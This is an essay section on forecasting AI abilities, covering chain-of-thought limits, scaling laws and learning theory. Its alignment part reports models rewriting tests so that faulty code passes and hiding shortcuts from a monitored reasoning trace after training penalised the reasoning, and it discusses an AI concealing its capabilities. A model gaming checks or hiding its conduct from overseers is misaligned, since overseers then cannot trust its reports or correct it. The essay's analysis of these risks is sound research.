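TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of rounds with a reasonable number of parts. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier proof that a transformer answering in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. The dial problem is in TC⁰, but the cups problem is not if TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, which is a standard assumption in complexity theory.

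A transformer can get around this limit by writing down the arrangement of the cups after each instruction. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can read the arrangement back and apply the next instruction. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps for different numbers of written steps.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | Steps if *n* is 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
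|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰, such as the dial |
| About log *n* | About 10 | Little more, as far as anyone has shown |
| About *n* | About 1,000 | Follow any system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| About *n*² | About 1,000,000 | Also find out whether one place is reachable from another by one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Varies | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

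The limits apply whatever the network's weights are. The abilities are less certain in practice, because Merrill and Sabharwal prove only that suitable weights exist in a slightly modified transformer, and training may not find them.

### Testing the limit

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turned this theory into numerical predictions. It used a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements, so a random guess is right 1.7% of the time. The theory predicts that a transformer's accuracy on long inputs will fall to 1.7% if the steps it writes are replaced with filler. Small transformers trained to write out their steps got every answer right on problems with up to 128 instructions. Replacing the steps with filler reduced their accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

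On the cup problem, transformers trained to answer without writing anything could follow about the first 8 instructions if they had two layers, about 30 with four layers, and about 110 with eight. On a dial with 60 positions, the transformers got everything right even with 128 instructions. Both problems have the same number of possible answers, so that number alone gives no reason to expect such different results.

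Like Carnot's law, the theory sets only an upper limit, and a third problem shows that trained transformers can fall short of it. This problem also has 60 possible answers, and a transformer could in principle solve it in one pass at any length. But the trained transformers got only 25% right at 128 instructions, because they had learned the part that depends on totals and were guessing the rest.

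He and colleagues then wrote the cup problem in words, as rotations of an object, and tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models on it. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, got 62% right with four rotations when it could write out its reasoning. Without written reasoning, no model scored above 3%. These low scores don't add support for the theory, because the models did equally badly on the dial problem, which the theory says they could solve in one pass. A lack of layers can't explain why the models failed at four rotations, since a much shallower transformer, with only four layers, had followed 30 instructions in the earlier experiment. The Qwen3 models had probably never learned to do this sort of problem without writing.

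### How much can models solve without visible reasoning?

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, He and colleagues let four open models write out their reasoning, then replaced it with filler and made them answer at once. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, and the largest solved the most. On a harder contest for strong school students, the largest model's accuracy fell by 82 points.

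Nobody has calculated how well a transformer could do on these benchmarks in one pass, so the results don't test the theory directly. They don't set a lasting limit either, because a larger model with more layers might solve many of the problems without writing out intermediate steps. The theorems don't rule this out, since they are about inputs of unbounded length and exam problems are short.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that other researchers doubt that models' written reasoning produces their answers. One study found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in open models' reasoning had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model performed no worse on a formal task. In another study, co-authored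 by Merrill, strings of dots worked in place of readable steps.

The theory can account for the dots. They give a transformer more positions to work on at once but no extra rounds, since their content is fixed in advance. They should therefore help with problems that it can divide into parallel parts, but not with long sequences like the cups. The theory can also account for redundant steps. When He and colleagues shuffled the sentences of a model's reasoning, accuracy hardly fell, probably because one of the sentences already stated the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing them all.

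Kambhampati's result is a good reason not to assume that the text means what it seems to mean. Merrill told Quanta that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense". The theorems require only that the tokens carry intermediate results, which people may not be able to read. So we can predict from the architecture that a transformer will need written steps for some long calculations, but not whether we will be able to follow them.

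Apple researchers reported that reasoning models collapse on harder puzzles. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI later told Quanta that their critique reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. If he is right, the failures came from training rather than architecture, and a theory of architecture alone could not have predicted when they would end.

More recent theories address when further reasoning helps. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws and Provable Benefits* (2026) proves that, in an artificial language, a model with a small memory for reasoning can match one that rereads exponentially more text. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a simplified model to predict that extra steps will sometimes reduce errors at first and then increase them. The same pattern appeared in a more realistic but still small network. *On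 the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, says that a central challenge is relating such formal results to real trained models.

### A law for the loss

The best-known quantitative forecasts in AI come from neural scaling laws. These predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

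L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the number of parameters therefore reduces the second term by about 21%, and doubling the data reduces the third by about 18%.

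Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a company with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. DeepMind's existing model, Gopher, was large but was trained on relatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model a quarter of the size, trained on more than four times as much text, would do better with similar compute. They then trained one, called Chinchilla.

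| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Cost of finite size | Cost of finite data | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reports a successful prediction, made before Chinchilla was built, that it would outperform Gopher. Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on a broad test of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher. The result changed how companies trained their models.

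Scaling laws are an intermediate case between a behavioural trend and a full lower-level theory. The trend in time horizons relates performance to a model's release date, while a scaling law relates it to how developers made the model. But researchers estimate the law's constants by measuring the loss of other models. When researchers at Epoch AI reanalysed Hoffmann and colleagues' data in 2024, they put the constant β at about 0.37 instead of 0.28, and there was no theory they could use to determine which value was right.

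Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, acknowledge that nobody can reliably calculate the exponents in scaling laws in advance from the data and architecture. Many researchers attribute the exponents to patterns in the data, but they may also depend on the architecture and the training method. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to early laws of physics such as Kepler's. Kepler found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. Astronomers could use this rule to work out the year of a newly discovered planet. The moons of Jupiter follow the same rule with a different constant, which astronomers had to measure until Newton explained where it came from.

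The formula also can't predict the effect of changing the kind of data. D is the number of tokens, whatever their content, so the predicted loss is the same whether a company removes half of its computer code or the same number of tokens of poetry. To learn the difference, the company would have to train some smaller models both ways and fit the constants again.

### From loss to particular abilities

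A language model's loss is easier to forecast than the abilities people want from it, such as writing programs or answering questions. Before finishing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI accurately predicted its loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Its forecast of GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems was also good. But on a task that involved judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed the trend and answered almost every question correctly.

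Part of the difficulty is that loss is averaged over all tokens, which can hide a new ability. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model learns arithmetic, so that the probability it gives the correct answer rises from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but the average loss falls by less than 0.00005, which is too small a change to notice.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues identified a further problem in a 2024 study of multiple-choice tests. Whether a model picks the right option depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. The table shows three ways a model might improve. In all three, the probability of the correct option rises from 10% to 20%, so the loss on that option falls by the same amount.

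| Best wrong option before | Best wrong option after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | Right both times |
| 15% | 15% | Wrong, then right |
| 15% | 25% | Wrong both times |

To forecast the score, we would have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues found that each step in converting probabilities into a score weakened the relationship between performance and scale.

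In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined earlier results and found that only 39% of cases showed a simple trend in task success as the loss fell. On other tasks, performance got worse, rose and fell, or showed no clear pattern. Small changes to the set-up, such as measuring the loss on different text, could also change the trend.

Scaling laws can still help forecast abilities despite these failures. Average scores across many tasks follow smoother trends than scores on single tasks, because irregularities partly cancel out. A developer can also often forecast a particular ability by testing several smaller models on it. That forecast relies on the smaller models' test results as well as the scaling law, so it will miss an ability that none of them has begun to show.

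### Is there a mechanics of learning?

Simon and colleagues believe that researchers are starting to replace fitted laws with derived ones. They call the emerging theory learning mechanics, by analogy with branches of physics, and require its predictions to be quantitative and testable by experiment. They point out that researchers know a neural network's architecture, data and learning rule exactly, and can record every weight at every step of training. Predicting how the network learns is still difficult because billions of weights affect one another.

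They offer five lines of evidence that a theory is possible. Some simplified networks have exact mathematical solutions. Others become simpler as their size approaches infinity, as with the ideal gas law, which comes from imagining infinitely many particles but works well for real gases. Some overall quantities, such as the loss, follow simple laws. Researchers can separate the effects of many training settings. Different networks also often behave alike. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

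The deep linear network, whose layers only multiply and add, is one of the solvable cases. Suppose such a network is learning facts about living things, and its data contain two independent patterns: animals move and plants don't (strength 4), and some birds can't fly (strength 1). In a two-layer network, the amount learned of each pattern, *u*, is the product of two weights, one from each layer. Training should bring *u* up to the pattern's strength, *s*.

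The learning rule changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the other weight. If the two weights start out equal, *u* grows at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow at first because *u* is close to zero, speeds up as *u* grows, and slows again as *u* approaches *s*. If *u* starts at u₀, its value at time *t* is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

With one layer, each pattern has a single weight, which grows at the rate s − u. The table compares the two networks when u₀ is 0.001.

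| Time | Strong pattern, two layers | Weak pattern, two layers | Either pattern, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2% | 78% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 52% | 97% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 99% |

The one-layer network learns both patterns together, while the two-layer network learns them one after the other. We can also predict that making u₀ ten times smaller would delay the strong pattern by about 0.3 units of time and the weak one by about 1.15, moving the stages further apart.

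In 2014, Andrew Saxe and colleagues derived solutions of this kind that closely matched experiments. The derivation requires uncorrelated inputs and carefully chosen starting weights. More realistic networks also often learn simple patterns before complex ones, but researchers can't usually calculate when a network will learn each pattern.

Some predictions do carry over to ordinary networks. Training is like walking down into a valley, where each step is the slope multiplied by a step size, η. In a valley with curvature *h*, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*h*. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, this factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step ends further away. The boundary between getting closer and getting further away is a curvature of 2/η, which here is 20.

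When researchers train typical networks on all their data at once, the curvature of the loss usually rises until it is close to 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stays there. Someone who knows the step size can therefore predict where the curvature will settle before training a network. Researchers discovered this plateau by experiment and explained it afterwards. They still can't explain why the curvature rises, except in simplified cases.

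The most practical result lets developers find a good step size on a small model and use it on a large one. Training a large model is too expensive to repeat with many step sizes. With the usual set-up, the best step size shrinks as the layers get wider, so the best value for a small model is wrong for a large one. Greg Yang and colleagues studied infinitely wide networks and worked out how to scale the starting weights and step sizes so that the best setting stays nearly constant as width grows. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at realistic widths.

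### Does any of this reach frontier models?

Researchers have worked on theories of neural networks for decades, and many doubt that one will ever explain today's language models. Simon and colleagues reply that sciences usually take decades to develop, and that theorists can now quickly test their ideas on successful networks. They expect a theory of language models to be very difficult to build, but think theories of small parts will be useful before then, as with the step size.

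Others think there is little point in people trying to work out how AI learns, because AI will do it first. Simon and colleagues expect the breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, at least for a while. They add that people will need a theory they can understand themselves, unless they are willing to let AI systems supervise one another. The second point is stronger, because even if an AI finds the theory, which may well happen as AI systems do more and more mathematics, people would still need to understand it.

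A more damaging objection is that the theory has explained or predicted little about frontier language models. Simon and colleagues concede that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Critics add that its main practical success, transferring step sizes, requires little of the theory, because engineers can find similar rules by experiment or from very simple models. Much of the rest explains regularities that people had already observed.

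The theory is also meant to describe overall quantities such as loss and curvature, not to identify the particular method that a network has learned. Simon and colleagues compare it to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. Physics constrains what an animal can do, but we wouldn't use it to predict whether a dog will come when called. Similarly, even a complete mechanics of learning might not let us predict whether the next model will be good at contract law.

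Some critics conclude that what is missing is a theory of data. Simon and colleagues agree that one is needed, alongside a theory of how networks learn from data. We could calculate what the deep linear network would learn, and when, only because we knew that its data contained two patterns, with strengths of 4 and 1. Nobody has a comparable list of the patterns in internet text, or knows which of them a model must learn to draft a sound contract.

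## Which questions about AI alignment depend on the difference?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Developers have to make some decisions before a system exists, such as whether to train it and what to leave out of its training data. They would like to know which abilities a new model will have, whether those abilities will appear slowly enough for anyone to react, and what the model will try to do. People who accept the same behavioural definition of intelligence disagree about all these questions because they have different views about what produces the behaviour.

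### Which abilities arrive together?

Developers would want an AI that can design medicines but doesn't know how to deceive anyone. Whether they can build one depends on how much the two abilities rely on the same mechanisms.

Suppose a developer wanted a self-driving system that could drive blue cars but not red ones. Keeping in lane and judging when to brake require the same skills whatever the car's colour, so a system that learned to drive blue cars could also drive red ones. The developer would have to add a separate check to stop it from driving red cars, and if that check failed, the system would drive them as well as it drives blue ones.

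AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, although some people had seriously predicted that this would require general intelligence. A general system trying to beat the champion Lee Sedol might work out that he would play worse if a phone call woke him at night and left him tired. AlphaGo could not form such a plan because it considered only legal moves on the board.

Most proposals for limiting an AI fall between these cases. Some researchers think an AI that only answers questions would be hard to turn into one that acts on its own, or that an AI could be a superhuman engineer while knowing little about human psychology. Others, who could agree with them about every test score so far, think the abilities in each pair overlap so much that an AI with one would soon have the other.

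How similar two tasks look is a poor guide to how much they share. To an ancient Greek, fighting with a spear and working at an anvil would have seemed to need separate skills, but we now know that both rely on the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps correct movements as we make them. Other tasks look alike but have little in common, such as scrambling a password and unscrambling it. A computer can scramble a long random password with a cryptographic hash function in about a millionth of a second, but as far as anyone knows, recovering the password from the result would take far longer than the age of the universe.

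Test scores show which abilities have gone together in existing systems, but not whether they will stay together in a system built differently. Suppose that across 20 models, skill at designing medicines correlates strongly with skill at designing poisons. Both skills might depend on understanding how molecules affect the body, in which case a company that removed every text about poisons from its training data would still get a model that could design them. Or the larger models might have been trained on more text about both subjects, in which case removing the texts about poisons would remove the ability. Either explanation would fit the correlation. The company could train a small model without those texts to find out which is right, but a small model might not understand molecules well enough to design poisons without them, even if a larger one would.

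Recent models have improved faster at mathematics and programming than at tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review sees the central question as how far progress on tasks that a computer can check carries over to other tasks. If choosing a good research direction uses much the same computation as debugging a program, progress should carry over well. Otherwise, companies will have to reward models directly for good choices, which is hard when it may take years to find out whether a research direction was good.

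### Does general ability arrive suddenly?

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues that general intelligence is a distinct mechanism, which a system either has or lacks. Ruthenis compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program given enough memory and time. A basic pocket calculator isn't Turing-complete and could never simulate the weather, however fast it ran, but an old home computer with enough extra memory eventually could. A modest difference in design can therefore greatly expand what a machine can do.

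In Ruthenis's account, the mechanism of general intelligence lets a system form a new concept and plan with it immediately, without practice. For example, if you had forgotten how to play noughts and crosses, and someone told you the rules and gave you an hour to think, you would probably win most of your games against a machine that moves at random. You might notice that the centre square lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and the middle of an edge on two, so the centre is a good place to start. You could work this out from the rules alone, before anyone had rewarded you for a good move.

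Ruthenis doubted that the language models of 2023 could do this. A model told that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 could work out that 3 plus vulpnftj is 2, but Ruthenis suggested that it was filling in a ready-made template for equations. A model with enough templates, some very abstract, could answer almost any question without being able to make a new template. As evidence, Ruthenis pointed out that models had produced no scientific breakthroughs, which is no longer a fair description of the best models. But Ruthenis also argued that a discovery might not settle the matter, because a model might make it by combining a known idea in physics with a known idea in biology when no single person knew both.

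This makes it hard to design a test for general intelligence. We could train a model on everything people knew up to a certain date and see whether it rediscovers what came next. If we test it on only the next few years, it might succeed by combining known ideas. If we test it on everything discovered from 1940 to 2020, most people would fail too, even though Ruthenis thinks they have general intelligence. A commenter suggested removing a whole field, such as computational complexity theory, from the training data, then giving the model the problems that led people to invent that field. Ruthenis agreed this was worth trying.

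Even if the mechanism appeared suddenly, it might have little effect at first, because it might have little computing power and the templates might usually override it. Similarly, people with modern brains hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built cities. Tests of an AI at this stage would mostly measure its templates, and safety methods that worked on it might fail once the mechanism took over. Ruthenis compares this to grokking, in which a network gradually builds up the parts of a method and its performance jumps once they are complete. Researchers with good enough tools for looking inside the network might predict the jump, but they would get little warning from its scores.

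### Is there a threshold left to cross?

A commenter who posts as cfoster0 doesn't think a general-purpose mechanism is enough to make a system capable. Even very simple systems can be Turing-complete, but they aren't good at anything until somebody finds useful programs for them to run. Engineers combined general-purpose computers with planning algorithms decades ago, and most of the improvement since has come from other changes. cfoster0 adds that engineers separately automated logic, strategy games, language and art, which people once thought all required some core of general intelligence. Humans may differ from other animals mainly because language and culture let them accumulate knowledge over generations.

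Ruthenis replied that language would be of little use to an animal that couldn't plan with the new concepts it learned that way. Ruthenis also argued that if every species had only its own specialised skills, some animals should succeed in ways we could never understand, yet people seem able to work out what any animal is doing. cfoster0 answered that animals baffled people at first, and people came to understand them by pooling observations over time. Both accounts explain why humans achieve so much more than chimpanzees, so we can't tell which is right from human achievements alone.

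The comparison with our ancestors is also a weak guide to AI. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the argument that humans are vastly more successful than other hominids, though little evolutionary time separates them, so AI might make a similar leap. But evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build cities or rockets, whereas AI researchers are trying to produce such abilities. AI Impacts also finds that large jumps are rare in the history of technology.

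Sudden gains can come without a new mechanism. Another commenter compared general intelligence to a geometric series, in which each improvement to an AI leads to a further improvement *r* times as large. The total is then 1/(1 − *r*) times the original improvement.

| *r* | Total effect of an improvement of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 | No limit |

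Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.5 to the total, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 5. The process is the same throughout, so someone who had seen only the first few rows might be badly surprised by the last.

### What do the steady gains of 2025 and 2026 show?

In August 2025 Greenblatt observed that progress had involved no very large jumps, although companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. The time horizons that Kinniment and colleagues measure have since kept doubling every few months. This is some evidence against sudden generality. Suppose that in 2023 someone thought the sudden and gradual views equally likely, and gave a 50% chance of seeing no jump by late 2026 if the sudden view was right and a 95% chance if the gradual view was right. Having seen no jump, they should now give the sudden view about 34%.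 Ruthenis expected general AI within ten years, so that prediction hasn't failed yet.

The measurements may also be too rough to reveal a jump. Cotra notes that the model that raised the best time horizon from about five hours to about twelve came out only two and a half months after its predecessor. If horizons double every 3.6 months, we would have expected about eight hours, but the new model's estimate was so uncertain that it might have been on the trend or far ahead of it.

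There is some evidence of a feedback loop like the one in the table. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thinks most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

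If such a loop is the deciding factor, AI abilities could increase rapidly without any new mechanism. We would need to know how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next to forecast when this would happen, and that depends on how companies do research as well as on how their models score.

### What will a capable system aim at?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that skill at steering, or bringing about some outcomes rather than others, doesn't determine which outcomes someone aims for. Two generals on opposite sides of a war, for example, may be equally skilled. But two people who get better at predicting the weather will agree more and more, because they correct their forecasts against the same weather. More data and computing power therefore tend to correct a model's mistaken predictions, but they don't automatically correct its aims and may just help it pursue the wrong aim more effectively.

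We can't infer which goals a system will pursue from a high score alone. Suppose one taxi driver in 100 is a thief, and thieves drive as well as anyone else. If your driver has passed an advanced driving test, the chance that he is a thief is still one in 100. Passing the test would change that chance only if driving skill and honesty were related, or if the examiners also checked criminal records.

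In most tests of AI, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, the tester supplies the goal. A good result shows that the system can pursue that goal under test conditions, but not what it would do if nobody gave it a goal or if it could gain more by ignoring the one it had. A proof that the system has an accurate world model wouldn't show this either.

Developers can instead count how often a system does something they don't want, but the count can fall while whatever causes the behaviour stays the same. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google. During reinforcement learning, a model may find a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts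 fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also says that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned in the model's reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning might have thought the model was cheating less than half as often.

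In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, at least in a small run that Google didn't use for any product. The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Anyone who knew how the penalty worked could have predicted the problem before training began. But Google's evidence came from another behavioural measure, the signs in the solutions, so the example also supports measuring behaviour in more than one way.

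Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If they cheat less because they have learned to do what people want, they will probably also behave well where nobody can check their work. They might not if they have instead learned which kinds of cheating people catch.

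Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is an early attempt at a theory of such causes. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common. As a simple example of such a pressure, suppose a model cheats on 10% of its attempts, and cheating earns the reward twice as often as honest work. If training reinforces each kind of attempt in proportion to its reward, the model will cheat on about 18% of attempts after one round and 31% after two. A developer who knew the starting rate and the rewards could predict these rates before training.

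### Are broad testing and gradual release enough?

Many people think developers can make AI safe without a theory of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered its mechanism. When a bridge falls, engineers use what they learn to build the next one. Similarly, developers can test a model on many kinds of task, release it to a few users, and fix what goes wrong before releasing it more widely.

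The best argument for this approach is that developers only have to predict the next model, which will probably resemble the last one, rather than a distant superintelligence. New models are expensive and improve fairly slowly during training, so no single model is likely to gain an overwhelming advantage before anyone notices.

Gradual release also provides far more evidence than laboratory testing can. If a model does nothing harmful in 3,000 varied trials, we can be 95% confident that it would cause harm in fewer than about one in 1,000 similar cases. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without harm. That would be a lot of work for a laboratory, but a popular model might handle that many requests in a day.

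This case for testing is convincing when failures are easy to notice and repair. But the shortcuts Google's model took were not easy to notice from its reasoning. A commenter on Ruthenis's post had hoped that AI agents would become general gradually while reasoning in readable language, which would give people several chances to get alignment right. The Google run shows that training can make readable reasoning less informative, so developers who rely on it need to know what their training rewards.

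Some failures might also be impossible to repair. A commenter on Ruthenis's Alignment Forum post asked whether developers could increase an AI's resources very slowly and stop once it was slightly better than people. Ruthenis thought this could work in principle. But he thought even an AI at the level of a human genius would be too dangerous to experiment on, and might hide what it could do. The commenter doubted that a slightly superhuman AI could defeat everyone, since there might not be enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies. If Ruthenis is right about the deception, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, because a deceptive system would try to produce the same record.

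## What would a definition need in order to predict from structure, and can there be one?

A deceptive AI and an honest one could have the same record of good behaviour, so anyone trying to tell them apart has reason to look for a definition that predicts from structure. It is much harder to write a definition that forecasts anything than one that merely mentions planning or world models.

A torch is a simple example of predicting from structure. If its battery stores 10 watt-hours and its bulb uses 2 watts, it should shine for about 5 hours. With a 1-watt bulb, it should shine for about 10. If we had only timed the torch with the 2-watt bulb, we could not have predicted how long it would shine with the 1-watt bulb.

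The forecast depends on structural quantities that we can measure without knowing the score we want to predict. If we could find the battery's energy only by timing this torch, we would learn nothing new from the figure of 10 watt-hours about how long the torch lasts. We can still measure structural quantities through other behaviour. For example, we could time the same type of battery in a radio and use the result to predict how long it will last in a torch.

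We also need a rule for deriving performance from those quantities. Knowing that a system contains a planner and a world model isn't enough unless we can work out how much better it would do with a better planner. The rule may be rough. McCoy and colleagues could predict only which of two tasks a language model would do worse on, and that was still useful.

The theory should have stated limits. Batteries deliver less energy in freezing weather, for example, and someone who doesn't know this may take the wrong torch up a mountain. It should also let us forecast correctly what happens when someone alters the structure. "Torches last five hours" and "torches last as long as the battery's energy divided by the bulb's power" give the same answer until someone fits a bulb with a different power. Finally, some possible results must count against the theory. If the 1-watt bulb went out after five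 hours and we could always reply that the battery must have held less energy, we would not have made a forecast.

Simon and colleagues want their theory of how neural networks learn to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Three of these qualities overlap with the requirements for the torch. "Mathematical" means the theory gives unambiguous quantitative statements, which requires a rule. "Predictive" means simple, repeatable experiments can check its claims. "Humble" means its limits are stated, and they expect it to fail for many small or hand-built networks. They don't list independent measurement, probably because researchers can already record everything about a network's training.

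The rest of their list goes further than prediction requires. By "fundamental" they mean that every assumption should eventually follow from a basic description of training. But we can predict how long a torch will last without deriving the battery's energy from its chemistry. A theory could also predict well without being intuitive or covering every aspect of a network. Their criterion of usefulness includes tools for designing datasets, which would require predicting how a model changes when its data changes.

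### From thermometer readings to moving molecules

People measured temperature long before they knew what it was. Early instrument makers filled thermometers with mercury, alcohol or water, and marked 0 where ice melts and 100 where water boils. The thermometers disagreed between those points. Chang's *Inventing Temperature* gives a set of readings in which mercury shows 50, alcohol 44 and water 26. To find out which was right, people needed to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they could trust.

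In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to escape this circle by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. On his scale water boiled at 80, so he reasoned that the mixture should be at 40. Mercury came closest of the thermometer liquids he tried, at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton, who had a different theory of heat, rejected the assumption and therefore the test.

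In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without a theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, mercury in ordinary glass showed 354 and mercury in crystal showed 360.5. Air thermometers passed, as two filled with air at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees.

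Regnault had found a very good behavioural measure. His test could have left two types of thermometer that were each consistent but disagreed with each other, just as two reference machines can rank the same agents differently, but air did much better than its rivals. Even so, nobody could work out from the readings alone what else would change when they pumped half the air out of a jar.

The kinetic theory of gases, which James Clerk Maxwell helped to develop, explained the readings by something beneath them. In this theory, a gas consists of molecules flying about in all directions, and it exerts pressure because they hit the walls. For N molecules of mass m in a volume V, the pressure is

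p = N × m × v² / (3V)

where v² is the average of their squared speeds. Temperature, counted from absolute zero, is proportional to the average energy of this motion. The pressure of air in a sealed thermometer therefore rises in proportion to its temperature.

Maxwell also derived something that no list of thermometer readings contains, the viscosity of a gas, which is its internal friction. Imagine a gas flowing in layers, each a little faster than the one below. Molecules wander between the layers and carry their momentum with them, which slows the faster layers and speeds up the slower ones. The friction depends on how many molecules cross and how far each travels between collisions. Roughly,

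viscosity = n × m × v × λ / 3

where n is the number of molecules in each unit of volume and λ is the average distance between collisions. For molecules of diameter d, λ is 1/(√2 × π × d² × n), so n cancels out. If we pump out half of the gas, half as many molecules cross between the layers, but each comes from twice as far away, where the speed of the gas differs twice as much. The viscosity stays the same.

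The only measurements available at the time suggested that viscosity increases with density. According to *New Foundations Laid by Maxwell and Boltzmann*, Maxwell expected his calculation, published in 1859, to lead to a refutation of the theory. He then tested it in London with his wife's help. Acoustics Today (2016) describes how they timed the swinging of a stack of discs as gas between the discs and some fixed plates slowed it down. The pressure of the gas made no difference to how quickly the discs slowed.

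Another of the theory's predictions failed. The speed of gas molecules is proportional to the square root of the temperature, and the theory predicted that viscosity would be too. Warming a gas from 300 K to 360 K should then make it about 10% more viscous. But Maxwell found that viscosity was proportional to the temperature itself, which would make the increase 20%. He had assumed that molecules were hard balls. The Cavendish Laboratory's *Maxwell's experiment on the viscosity of gases* explains that his result would make sense if molecules instead repelled one another with a force that falls with the fifth power of the distance. Later measurements on air fell between the two predictions. Revising an assumption after seeing the result is less impressive than predicting it, but the revised theory also made predictions that others could test.

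The theory applies to gases that nobody has made. A gas with molecules of the same size but four times as heavy should be twice as viscous at the same temperature. The theory also has limits. At a millionth of atmospheric pressure, air molecules would travel several centimetres between collisions. In a smaller container, the molecules hit the walls before they hit each other, so λ can't grow any further, and pumping out more gas does reduce the friction.

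The history of temperature also suggests that a property can have a structural theory even if it is multiply realisable. Physicists eventually found a definition of temperature that covers gases, solids and radiation, even though the radiation inside a hot oven contains no molecules. Maxwell's formula for viscosity, however, applies only to gases.

### How do proposed structural definitions compare?

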